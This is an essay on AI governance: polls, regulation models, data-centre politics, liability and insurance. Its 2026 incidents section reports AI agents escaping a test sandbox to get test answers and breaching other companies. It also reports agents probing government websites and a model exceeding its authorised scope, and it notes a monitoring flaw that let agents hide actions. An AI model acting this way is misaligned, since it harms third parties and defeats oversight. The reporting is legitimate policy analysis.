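Three national polls from 2026 covered the pace of AI and who should control it. Fox News reported the January poll in *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) and the May poll in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports the September poll, which the Associated Press ran with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Each poll has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

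| Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 23–26 January, 1,005 registered voters | Pace at which the US is using AI | About 60% too fast, 30% right, 6% too slow |
| Same poll | Federal government's ability to regulate AI | 36% have confidence in it, 63% lack it |
| 15–18 May, 1,002 registered voters | Urgency of government action on AI regulation | 40% extremely urgent, 37% very urgent |
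| Same poll | What regulation should put first | 80% protecting the public interest, 19% promoting innovation |
| 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Pace at which AI is developing in the US | 64% too fast, about a quarter right, 8% too slow |
| Same poll | Party that would handle AI better | 23% Democrats, 21% Republicans, 39% neither |

Between the January and September polls, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and the story was in the news for weeks. The share of people who thought AI was moving too fast rose only from about 60 to 64 per cent. That rise could be due to chance, or to the polls' slightly different questions and different groups of respondents. Public unease came before the summer's accidents. The accidents may have made people care more about an opinion they already held, but these questions don't measure that.

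Answers also depend on what a question offers as the alternative. It is easy to tell a pollster that the public interest matters more than innovation when the question includes no drawback. A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September raised the drawback of falling behind China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it, partly because most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China does. It would be hard for the United States to slow down and still develop AI faster than China unless China slowed down too. However, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in the September AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults called competition with China a highly important aim for AI policy, while about eight in ten said this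 of keeping AI under human control.

People also doubt those who might slow AI development. CBS News found that they tend not to think AI companies will manage the technology responsibly by themselves, and that most have little faith in the government's ability to regulate it. *Người Mỹ lo ngại về những tác động của Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Văn Hóa, gives a second-hand figure from an American poll in May, in which 69 per cent said they did not trust AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

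### Why distrust and use can rise together

More businesses took up AI while the public was saying this. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026, reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, as measured by the same Census Bureau question.

Polls of young adults suggest that many people who use AI also doubt it. In January, 45 per cent of voters under 30 said AI had helped them personally, compared with 26 per cent of all voters. The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* cites a Gallup finding that 47 per cent of adults aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, up from 27 per cent in 2024. In the May poll, however, voters under 30 were less likely than those over 65 to call regulation urgent (69 per cent against 84).

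People can rationally use a technology they distrust. A junior accountant who fears that AI will shrink her profession has a good reason to learn it before her colleagues do. If she refuses, she falls behind, and her refusal has no noticeable effect on the industry. In many offices, the employer decides whether staff use AI.

A developer can become less popular and still sell more, so sales figures are poor evidence that society accepts a technology. Distrust alone costs developers little revenue. It can restrain them only through politics, where a person can ask for a rule that binds everybody instead of being the only one to give something up.

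### When users trust only good regulators

Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which people copy whoever is doing better, so it doesn't need to assume that anyone is well informed. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses it to model users, developers and regulators. In each round, one user, one developer and one regulator interact. The user either adopts an AI system or doesn't. The developer either follows the safety rules, at an extra cost c_P, or breaks them. The regulator either enforces the rules, at an extra cost c_R, or doesn't.

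A user who adopts an AI system gets a benefit b_U if it is safe and ε·b_U if it is unsafe. An unsafe system is better than none if ε is positive and worse if ε is negative. The developer earns money from each adoption, less a penalty u if it built an unsafe system and the regulator enforces the rules. The regulator receives funding b_R whenever the user adopts.

Let x be the share of users who adopt and z the share of regulators who enforce. Developers do better by following the rules when

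u·x·z > c_P

In the basic version, regulators get the same funding whether or not they enforce the rules, so they stop enforcing them to save money. Developers then face no penalty and stop following the rules. Users stay away and the market collapses if ε is negative, but if it is positive, everyone ends up using unsafe products.

This last outcome resembles what the polls and adoption figures show, but is more extreme. The model counts any adoption as trust, so a person who uses a product every day counts as trusting even if she tells a pollster that she distrusts the company behind it. Her use supports the developer, and her opinion does not affect the payoffs.

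One remedy is to reward regulators for catching developers who cut corners. This helps for a while, but successful regulators run out of offenders to catch. With the values from one set of the researchers' simulations, and if every user adopts AI, developers gain by complying when more than a third of regulators enforce the rules, and regulators gain by enforcing them only while more than a third of developers cheat. Enforcement and cheating can then rise and fall in an endless cycle.

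The other remedy is for users to adopt a system only if its regulator has a good reputation. A lax regulator then loses its users, and its funding goes with them. From the paper's equations it follows that, once all three groups behave well, nobody gains by stopping as long as two conditions hold:

u > c_P and b_R > c_R

The penalty must exceed the cost of complying, and the regulator's funding must exceed the cost of enforcement. In the simulations, where funding was 4 units, safe development took hold when enforcement cost 0.5 units and failed when it cost 5. The second condition may be hard to meet for advanced AI, because testing the most capable models takes expensive computers and staff whom developers also want to hire.

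The hopeful result depends on users who know each regulator's record and will do without the product if the record is bad. Users are unlikely to know these records when they struggle to judge the product itself. Adoption also rose even though most voters doubted the government's ability to regulate AI, which suggests that a bad record would not make users give up the product. The model also treats the relationship as a single interaction. *Trust or Check?* (2026) instead models repeated interactions and defines trust as checking the AI less. Trust in this sense creates a further danger, because incentives on both sides can let companies shift more and more risk onto users who have stopped checking.

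### When non-users bear the cost

In Alalawi's model, only users suffer harm. *Norms for Beneficial A.I* (Fernandes, Santos and Lopes, 2022), a simulation first released in 2019, examines the effects on everyone else. It distinguishes adoption, an individual's decision to let an AI system act for her, from acceptance, society's opinion of such systems, which influences the law.

The simulated society has 500 people who meet in pairs, and each person chooses one of four actions. Each combination of actions transfers some amount from one person to the other and adds, on average, a small surplus for both. People know these payoffs only roughly, while an AI system has their exact values and can predict what an unaided person will do. A person's wealth is the total they get from dealing once with everybody. People tend to copy those who are richer, but they can adopt AI only if their wealth is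 above its price, which is a quarter of average wealth in a society without AI.

There are four kinds of AI system. One reasons as a person does, but with perfect information. A selfish one uses its predictions to get as much as possible for its owner. A utilitarian one maximises the combined payoff of both parties. The fourth, which the researchers call Human Conscious, tracks how unaided people have fared against it and how they would have fared against another person. It looks for actions that benefit its owner as long as those people are no worse off overall, and for actions that benefit them when they fall behind.

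| Systems on offer | Share of people using AI | Average wealth of users | Average wealth of non-users | Inequality (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 149 | 0.17 |
| Human reasoning, perfect information | 60% | 229 | 38 | 0.38 |
| Selfish only | 25% | 510 | 31 | 0.70 |
| Utilitarian only | 0% | – | 149 | 0.17 |
| Human Conscious only | 40% | 168 | 172 | 0.15 |
| All four in competition | 54%, all selfish | 370 | −104 | 0.88 |

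The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone is equally wealthy and 1 when inequality is greatest. If everyone used the utilitarian system, average wealth would be 378, but nobody adopts it because others can exploit it, much as people exploited cooperative machines in the experiments by Karpus and colleagues. Human Conscious is the only system that people adopt and that leaves both users and non-users better off. Adoption stops at about 40 per cent because by then the two groups do about equally well.

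When all four systems compete, the selfish one wins. The people it impoverishes have reason to object, but by then they are too poor to buy AI for themselves. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that a society would need regulation to get the Human Conscious system. Their simulation contains no voters or officials, so it does not test whether anyone would act on the non-users' grievance.

The Human Conscious rule would also be hard to enforce. It requires estimating how a stranger would have done if she had dealt with a person instead of an AI, and the simulation supplies the correct answer. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants would have to estimate how each rejected applicant would have fared with a human recruiter, and it would have a motive to estimate low.

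### Voters and data centres

The congressional elections of November 2026 tested whether the public's grievances reach officials. Those grievances were mainly about data centres, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI. Data centres need local permits to operate.

The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that 41 local measures to restrict data centres were on ballots in ten states in the 2026 midterms, and that voters sided with the industry on only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Some measures banned construction, while others were only advisory. Democrats who campaigned partly for a pause in construction won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) adds that pro-AI super PACs, political groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections, struggled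 to turn their money into victories.

It is less certain how much AI mattered to these voters. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 per cent of voters in an NBC News exit poll called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. The Free Press Journal describes the same question as being about "AI and data centers", which is broader. In a Marquette poll before the election, Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked them as less important than the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

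People can act more easily on a grievance about a building than on one about a model's behaviour. Residents can see a data centre, they blame it for their electricity bills, and they can identify the official who approved it and vote them out. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott said that the state would stop issuing permits. Abbott lost the election after the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some and his opponent called it a pause "in name only".

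But the vote does little to reward benevolent behaviour, because a town that refuses a data centre raises costs equally for careful and careless developers. In the formula, both lose profit regardless of p. Scarcer computing power could also discourage some safety work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing used by the activity it watches, so monitoring costs more when computing does. Developers may also build elsewhere, as some analysts expect. The vote would do more to reward benevolence if the new officials made permits depend on how a developer tests and supervises its models, but the ballot measures concerned construction, energy and local consent.

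### The break-ins and pauses of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*, OpenAI said the agents had been trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models were running without their usual safety guardrails because OpenAI had meant them to stay inside the test environment.

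Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, but the cause was unknown until OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's August technical report and Fortune. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest breach was in April, so the public had not heard about it for months. OpenAI's scandal may have pushed Anthropic to look for similar breaches or to admit them, although the timing alone can't prove this.

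Many more incidents never made the news. After July, OpenAI began a broad review of its models' activity. By 23 October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The publicity about one break-in helped uncover others, but the company still decided what to look for and whom to tell.

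On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, and said its largest planned training run would stay on hold. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, its next model, might reach "Critical", a cybersecurity threshold in the company's own framework for dangerous capabilities. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, said that everything the company was doing was meant to prevent another Hugging Face incident.

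Security and internal testing explain this pause better than law does, since neither reason was an order from a court or regulator. Public pressure is harder to rule out, because the break-in had embarrassed the company very publicly. But a break-in of that kind also shows that containment has failed, which would alarm a developer even if nobody else knew. The evidence about Astra came from inside the company, which reached its conclusion on 7 August, before customers could use the model. OpenAI also accepted substantial engineering work and delays to its research.

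The September pause makes it a little easier to tell the explanations apart. During training, a research model got limited access to the internet and reached another company's chatbot. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause ended on 1 October, so it began around 20 September, before OpenAI announced it late that month. Outsiders could not have demanded a response to an incident they had not heard of, so OpenAI's own discovery explains the timing best. However, the Associated Press connected the pause with earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. If that is right, concern about officials' reactions may have mattered more than OpenAI's account suggests.

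During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences, and it fixed the flaws they found. It then resumed training with internet access blocked, but did not announce the restart until three weeks later, on 23 October, so anyone who thought it premature could not object in time.

The clearest case of a developer giving up sales is GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that the company holds back models such as this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The test results are the obvious explanation for the decision. Customers' interests also favoured holding the model back, since buyers already reward systems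 that follow instructions. The decision is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model that was dangerous only to people other than its customers.

Companies also have a reason to describe their motives flatteringly, because "we chose to meet our standards" sounds better than "we feared Congress". Public pressure can restrain a developer without any protest, if the developer expects one. If a second serious break-in had happened after July, the public would already have known about the first, and insiders were calling for restraint in the staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* and in Dario Amodei's September essay. OpenAI had good reason to think that k had gone up. Nobody outside the company can say how much of its caution came from that expectation and how much it would have shown anyway.

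The pauses mostly produced containment measures. OpenAI says that during research it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on isolation and monitoring. It has also begun to require safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use. It names its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board as overseeing these decisions. Outside checks remain limited. On 22 October the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

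## Legal liability and insurance

Courts usually act after someone has been hurt, by making whoever caused the harm pay for it. No court ordered OpenAI to pause its training in 2026, for example. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, even when the people at risk never bought its product.

In most accident cases the injurer pays only if it was negligent, meaning that it took less care than a reasonable person would have. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand turned this standard into arithmetic, in a case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank. On his rule, it is negligent to leave out a precaution if

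B < P·L

where B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so economists compare the cost with the reduction in expected harm. Suppose a filter costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 million harm from 10 to 4 per cent. It prevents $3 million of expected harm, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. If the filter cost $4 million, leaving it out would be reasonable.

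Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product however careful it was. It would still buy the $2 million filter, because the filter saves it $3 million in expected damages. A strictly liable developer also bears the remaining 4 per cent, which falls on the victims under negligence. Because a careful developer doesn't pay for that harm under negligence, it may sell a risky product more widely than it should, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Negligence also requires the court to work out which precautions were worth taking, which is hard when only a few companies understand the technology. American courts often have to do this under strict liability too, because many states treat a design as defective only if the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen a safer one.

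Either rule can make a developer's interests match the public's, but only if the developer pays for all the harm it causes. In the earlier formula, this means q is 1 and A is at least as large as H. The damages term then equals the expected harm, p(s)·H. In the first worked example, moving from low to high safety effort prevented $150 million of expected harm but saved the developer only $30 million in expected damages. With full payment, the developer would have saved all $150 million.

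### Why developers often pay less

A victim usually has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's fault or the product's defect. Suppose that a chatbot's bad medical advice causes 40 of every 100 similar injuries, but nobody can tell which 40. Each victim can show only a 40 per cent chance that the advice caused the injury, so the developer may pay nobody. If the advice caused 60 of the injuries, the developer might have to pay all 100 victims. Developers also hold much of the evidence. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that many AI companies' secrecy about safety measures, testing and governance makes it hard to establish liability after harm. They propose that developers document their safety work.

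Misuse makes it harder to hold developers liable. A court may decide that a hacker's crime, rather than the developer's carelessness, was the legal cause of the damage. American courts also generally refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, such as a shop's lost sales when a cyberattack shuts down its bank.

A developer can limit its liability by contract. OpenAI's standard terms for individual users cap its liability at $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater, and send most disputes in the United States to private arbitration. These terms don't bind people who never agreed to them, and courts may refuse to enforce them against an injured consumer. Large business customers can sometimes get suppliers to accept more liability instead. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that, to keep up sales, AI suppliers have offered unlimited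 indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses from legal claims. Contracts may therefore give the most protection to the buyers best able to look after themselves.

Legislators can also grant immunity. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects American websites from most lawsuits over what other people post, although it is doubtful whether it covers text written by a company's own model. X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026) describes an Illinois bill that would have given AI companies broad protection from liability. OpenAI supported the bill until May 2026, when it endorsed compulsory outside audits instead.

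Some proposals would grant developers legal immunity only if they meet certain standards. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, has suggested that government-licensed private bodies certify developers who volunteer for it. *Liability for Misuse of Models* explains that certified developers would be immune from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. This could improve safety if the standards made developers take more care than the threat of lawsuits does. But *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (Stout, 2026) points out that developers in such schemes pay the firms that judge them, much as banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. A lax certifier would then be worse than none, because victims would lose their right to sue the developer.

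Finally, most victims never sue. Localio, Lawthers and colleagues (1991) examined hospital records in New York and estimated that fewer than 2 per cent of injuries from negligent medical care led to a malpractice claim. Patients often can't judge the quality of their care even after receiving it, and the same is true of much of what AI systems offer. A person who loses $300 to bad tax advice may not notice, and if she does, a lawyer would cost more than she lost. People with small claims can sue together in a class action, but consumer contracts often forbid it.

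If developers pay for only one in four of the harms they cause, a court can restore their incentive to prevent harm by awarding four times the damage in the cases it hears. Polinsky and Shavell make this argument in *Punitive Damages* (1998). It works only if the developer can afford the larger award.

### Harm larger than the company

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example from Ball in which a criminal uses one of Anthropic's models in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, while Anthropic is worth only $800 billion. Even a judgment for a fifth of the damage would bankrupt the company. Ball concludes that Anthropic has little incentive to prevent such a disaster if prevention is expensive today.

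Baker assumes the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance, which makes the expected harm $500 million. The owners can't lose more than the $800 billion their company is worth, so their own expected loss is at most $80 million, or 16 cents for each dollar of expected harm. A $100 million safeguard that removed the danger would prevent $500 million in expected harm, but it would cost the owners more than it saved them.

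Baker uses a lower cap of $400 billion, because much of a company's value is goodwill and a claim of that size would already bankrupt it. But bankruptcy would cost the owners all $800 billion, so that figure better measures their incentive. The $400 billion figure may be closer to what victims could collect.

He also models how much the company would spend on safety. His figures fit a rule that every additional $20 million of spending cuts the risk by 90%. The middle row of this table applies the same rule to a loss of $800 billion.

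| Most the company can lose | Its expected loss before any spending | Spending that suits it best | Expected harm to society that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $40 million | $13.3 million | $109 million |
| $800 billion | $80 million | $19.3 million | $54 million |
| $5 trillion (the full harm) | $500 million | $35.2 million | $8.7 million |

(For the top row Baker gives $122 million of remaining risk, which seems to include the $13.3 million spent.)

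On these assumptions, Ball's claim of "little incentive" is too strong, since the $800 billion company spends more than half of what it should. But the remaining harm is about six times as large as it would be with full payment, because the company has no reason to spend the further $15.9 million that would have removed most of it. The incentive is much weaker for small developers. A start-up worth $800 million with an equally dangerous model would have an expected loss of $80,000, and on Baker's rule it would spend nothing.

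The calculation also assumes that the company would certainly have to pay. In Ball's example, a criminal carried out the attack and much of the damage would be purely financial, so the company might never face a $5 trillion judgment.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

The best-known AI lawsuits concern much smaller harms, which the companies can afford to pay for. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the role-playing chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer killed himself. She alleged that the product was defective, that the company was negligent, and that a chatbot had drawn her son into an emotional and sexual relationship. She also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology.

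In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in a federal court in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She declined, at that stage, to accept the company's argument that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle this case and several similar ones on undisclosed terms. As a result, no appeal court reviewed the ruling, and no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

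Character Technologies announced new protections on the day Garcia sued. In late 2025 it went much further and banned users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, which must have driven away some of its most enthusiastic customers. But by then federal regulators had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and California had passed a law on them, so the ban can't be attributed to Garcia's lawsuit alone.

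Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* (Thubron) reports their claim that OpenAI had put profit above children's safety, sold a defective product and failed to warn parents of known dangers. The company denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before using the product, had sought help from people who ignored him, and had broken terms of use that forbid asking for advice about suicide. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to behave.

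OpenAI introduced parental controls the month after the Raines sued. According to Thubron, it also stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, but relaxed some mental-health restrictions a month later. Both companies acted long before any verdict, so a lawsuit can evidently change a product through publicity and the fear of losing. However, the changes mostly covered the kinds of users and conversations that had led to the lawsuits.

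Some of these cases concern people who never used the product. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that his estate sued OpenAI in federal court and hers sued in a California court. On 13 April 2026 the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, allowed both cases to continue. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT's design led to the mother's death was a different question from whether it led to the son's suicide. Liability can thus give a bystander's family a remedy that the market doesn't, if they can prove that the product caused the harm.

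*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints against the company on 13 and 14 October, eight of them from state attorneys general. Florida had already sued in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI advertised harmful products as safe. They also argue that its models' sycophancy is evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged, and they cite the Hugging Face break-in. Iowa brings a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents.

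A state can sue on behalf of people who would never sue on their own. Under many consumer protection laws, it needs to prove only that a company misled the public, not that a chatbot caused a particular injury. But such cases put pressure on what developers promise as well as what they build, so a developer could respond by promising less.

California's courts have grouped many of the private cases into one coordinated proceeding. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, is among the newest plaintiffs. Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy group that brought the case, accuses OpenAI of negligence that led to his death. His father told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Few victims of other products have had such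 an exact record of what happened, but it can't show what the boy would have done without the chatbot. When KQED published its article on 1 December 2026, it was still unclear whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, including AI systems. Manufacturers are strictly liable to individuals for defects that cause death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to personal property or the loss of personal data. They can't exclude this liability by contract.

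The directive also makes defects and their effects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, was likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. Unless the member state has ruled this defence out, it can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of poorly understood systems will probably try this defence. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or damage to business property, and it doesn't require a developer to have enough money to pay compensation.

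A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue because someone was at fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had led to what the system did. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022, said in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Fault-based claims over AI therefore still depend on each country's rules.

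In the United States, most of these cases depend on state law. California has done the most to adapt its law to AI. Since January 2026, a defendant there can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. People injured by a breach of the state's new safety rules for companion chatbots can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers, requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It gives victims no new right to sue, but the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, a trivial amount for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

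Some federal politicians have tried to limit state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state's law by itself, and ordinary negligence and consumer protection law long predates AI. Nine states have sued OpenAI since the order. Other politicians want more liability, and a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley would let victims sue AI developers under a federal product liability law.

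### What insurers can do

Insurance can replace a rare, uncertain loss with a yearly premium. If insurers charge careless AI developers more, those developers have a reason to take more care before anyone is hurt. Tomei and colleagues describe this effect in commercial property, where insurers raised premiums for buildings in places prone to natural disasters and owners made improvements, such as new roofs, to get better rates. Cyber insurers likewise charge less to companies with good security, or refuse to cover those without it.

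Companies that use AI also have a reason to want cover. Tomei and colleagues value an investment in AI as

RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the return might vary, and λ is how much the company dislikes that variation. Suppose a hospital chain expects to gain $10 million from an AI system, with a variation of $20 million, and its λ is 0.3. The investment is worth $4 million to it. If insurance lowers the expected gain to $8 million but the variation to $5 million, the investment is worth $6.5 million. Here E(X) is the company's own return. Harm to strangers enters the sum only if the company expects to pay for it, so insurance mostly passes on the incentives that the law has already created.

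Insurers also need to know how likely losses are, and AI makes that difficult. Model failures are hard to explain, the law is unsettled, and thousands of companies may build on the same few models. A flaw in one popular model could produce a thousand claims on the same day, which would be harder for an insurer to cover than a thousand unrelated house fires spread over a year.

Many insurers have therefore become less willing to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them yet. An exclusion can make a solvent company more careful,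 because the company has to pay for its own accidents. It has much less effect on a company that would go bankrupt instead, and it leaves the victims without an insurer to pay them.

Specialist companies have begun to sell narrow cover. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy in 2025 with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. These policies could reward reliability, which business customers already want, but they are far too small for Ball's $5 trillion. Even the global reinsurance industry, which insures insurers, had only $715 billion in capital at the end of 2024, according to the broker Aon.

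A judgment-proof developer also has little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily, since most of the benefit of a very large policy would go to the people the developer harmed. Governments would have to require the insurance, as most do for drivers.

### Charging developers for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes making AI developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that courts should add punitive damages when an AI system does moderate harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. Weil also favours strict liability for dangerous AI systems and compulsory insurance. *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview with him on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, presents liability as an alternative to predicting dangers and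 setting safety standards in advance.

Ball's example shows how large such damages would have to be. If the company can pay at most $800 billion, then $4.2 trillion of the harm is uncollectable. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each year, the expected uncollectable harm is $420 million a year. If related near misses have a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, a court would have to add $42 billion to the damages for each one to make up for this, because 1 per cent of $42 billion is $420 million. The company could pay this, and it would have a reason to prevent the near misses and whatever causes them.

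The extra damages become unworkable if near misses are rarer. At 1 in 1,000 they are $420 billion, and below about 1 in 1,900 they exceed the value of the company. Some disasters might give no warning. Caplan accepted that an AI with indifferent goals could behave well until it was almost certain of winning, and such a system would produce no near misses to punish.

American law is another obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If a near miss did $100 million of harm, an extra $42 billion would be 420 times the compensation. Weil's scheme would therefore require a large change in the law. Judges and juries would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and an estimate ten times too high would make the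 damages ten times too high.

The most troubling objection is that liability can discourage developers from looking for dangers, because a company that investigates a danger creates documents that a victim's lawyer can later use to show that it knew. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that liability after the fact is inadequate by itself for frontier AI and in some respects perverse, because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. Higher damages would give developers more reason to stay ignorant and secretive. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation that lets governments or neutral experts check developers' investigations before harm occurs. Courts could also treat a failure to investigate as negligence, but only if they learned of the failure.

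A different proposal, in Lawfare and Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make all frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them can't pay for. It is modeled on the American associations through which insurers cover claims that a bankrupt competitor can't pay. If five developers were worth $800 billion each, victims could in principle collect $4 trillion of Ball's $5 trillion. The developer at fault would still lose only its own $800 billion, so its direct incentive to prevent the damage would hardly change. The other four would have a strong new reason to monitor it, but they could do so only if it gave them enough access.

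### What liability did to other products

It is hard to show whether liability makes products safer. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell looked at studies of private aircraft, cars and the childhood whooping cough vaccine, and found no statistical evidence that product liability had made these products safer. They argued that liability adds little for widely sold products, because customers and regulators already push manufacturers towards safety. They also argued that its costs are high, since getting a dollar to a victim takes roughly another dollar in legal and administrative expenses. Goldberg and Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), defending both liability's deterrent effect and its role in giving injured people redress.

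Polinsky and Shavell's argument applies less well to AI because it assumes that customers learn about dangers and that regulators set standards. AI customers often can't judge what they are buying, and there is still little regulation, so liability has more room to improve safety. However, the lack of clear evidence that liability has made even thoroughly studied products safer should lower confidence that lawsuits alone will make AI safe.

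There is better evidence on innovation. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared American manufacturers with different liability costs. Low and moderate costs were associated with more product research, and very high costs with less. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15 per cent. The effect appeared more in product design than in production methods, which is consistent with companies redesigning products to avoid lawsuits. The study measured research and new products, but not injuries.

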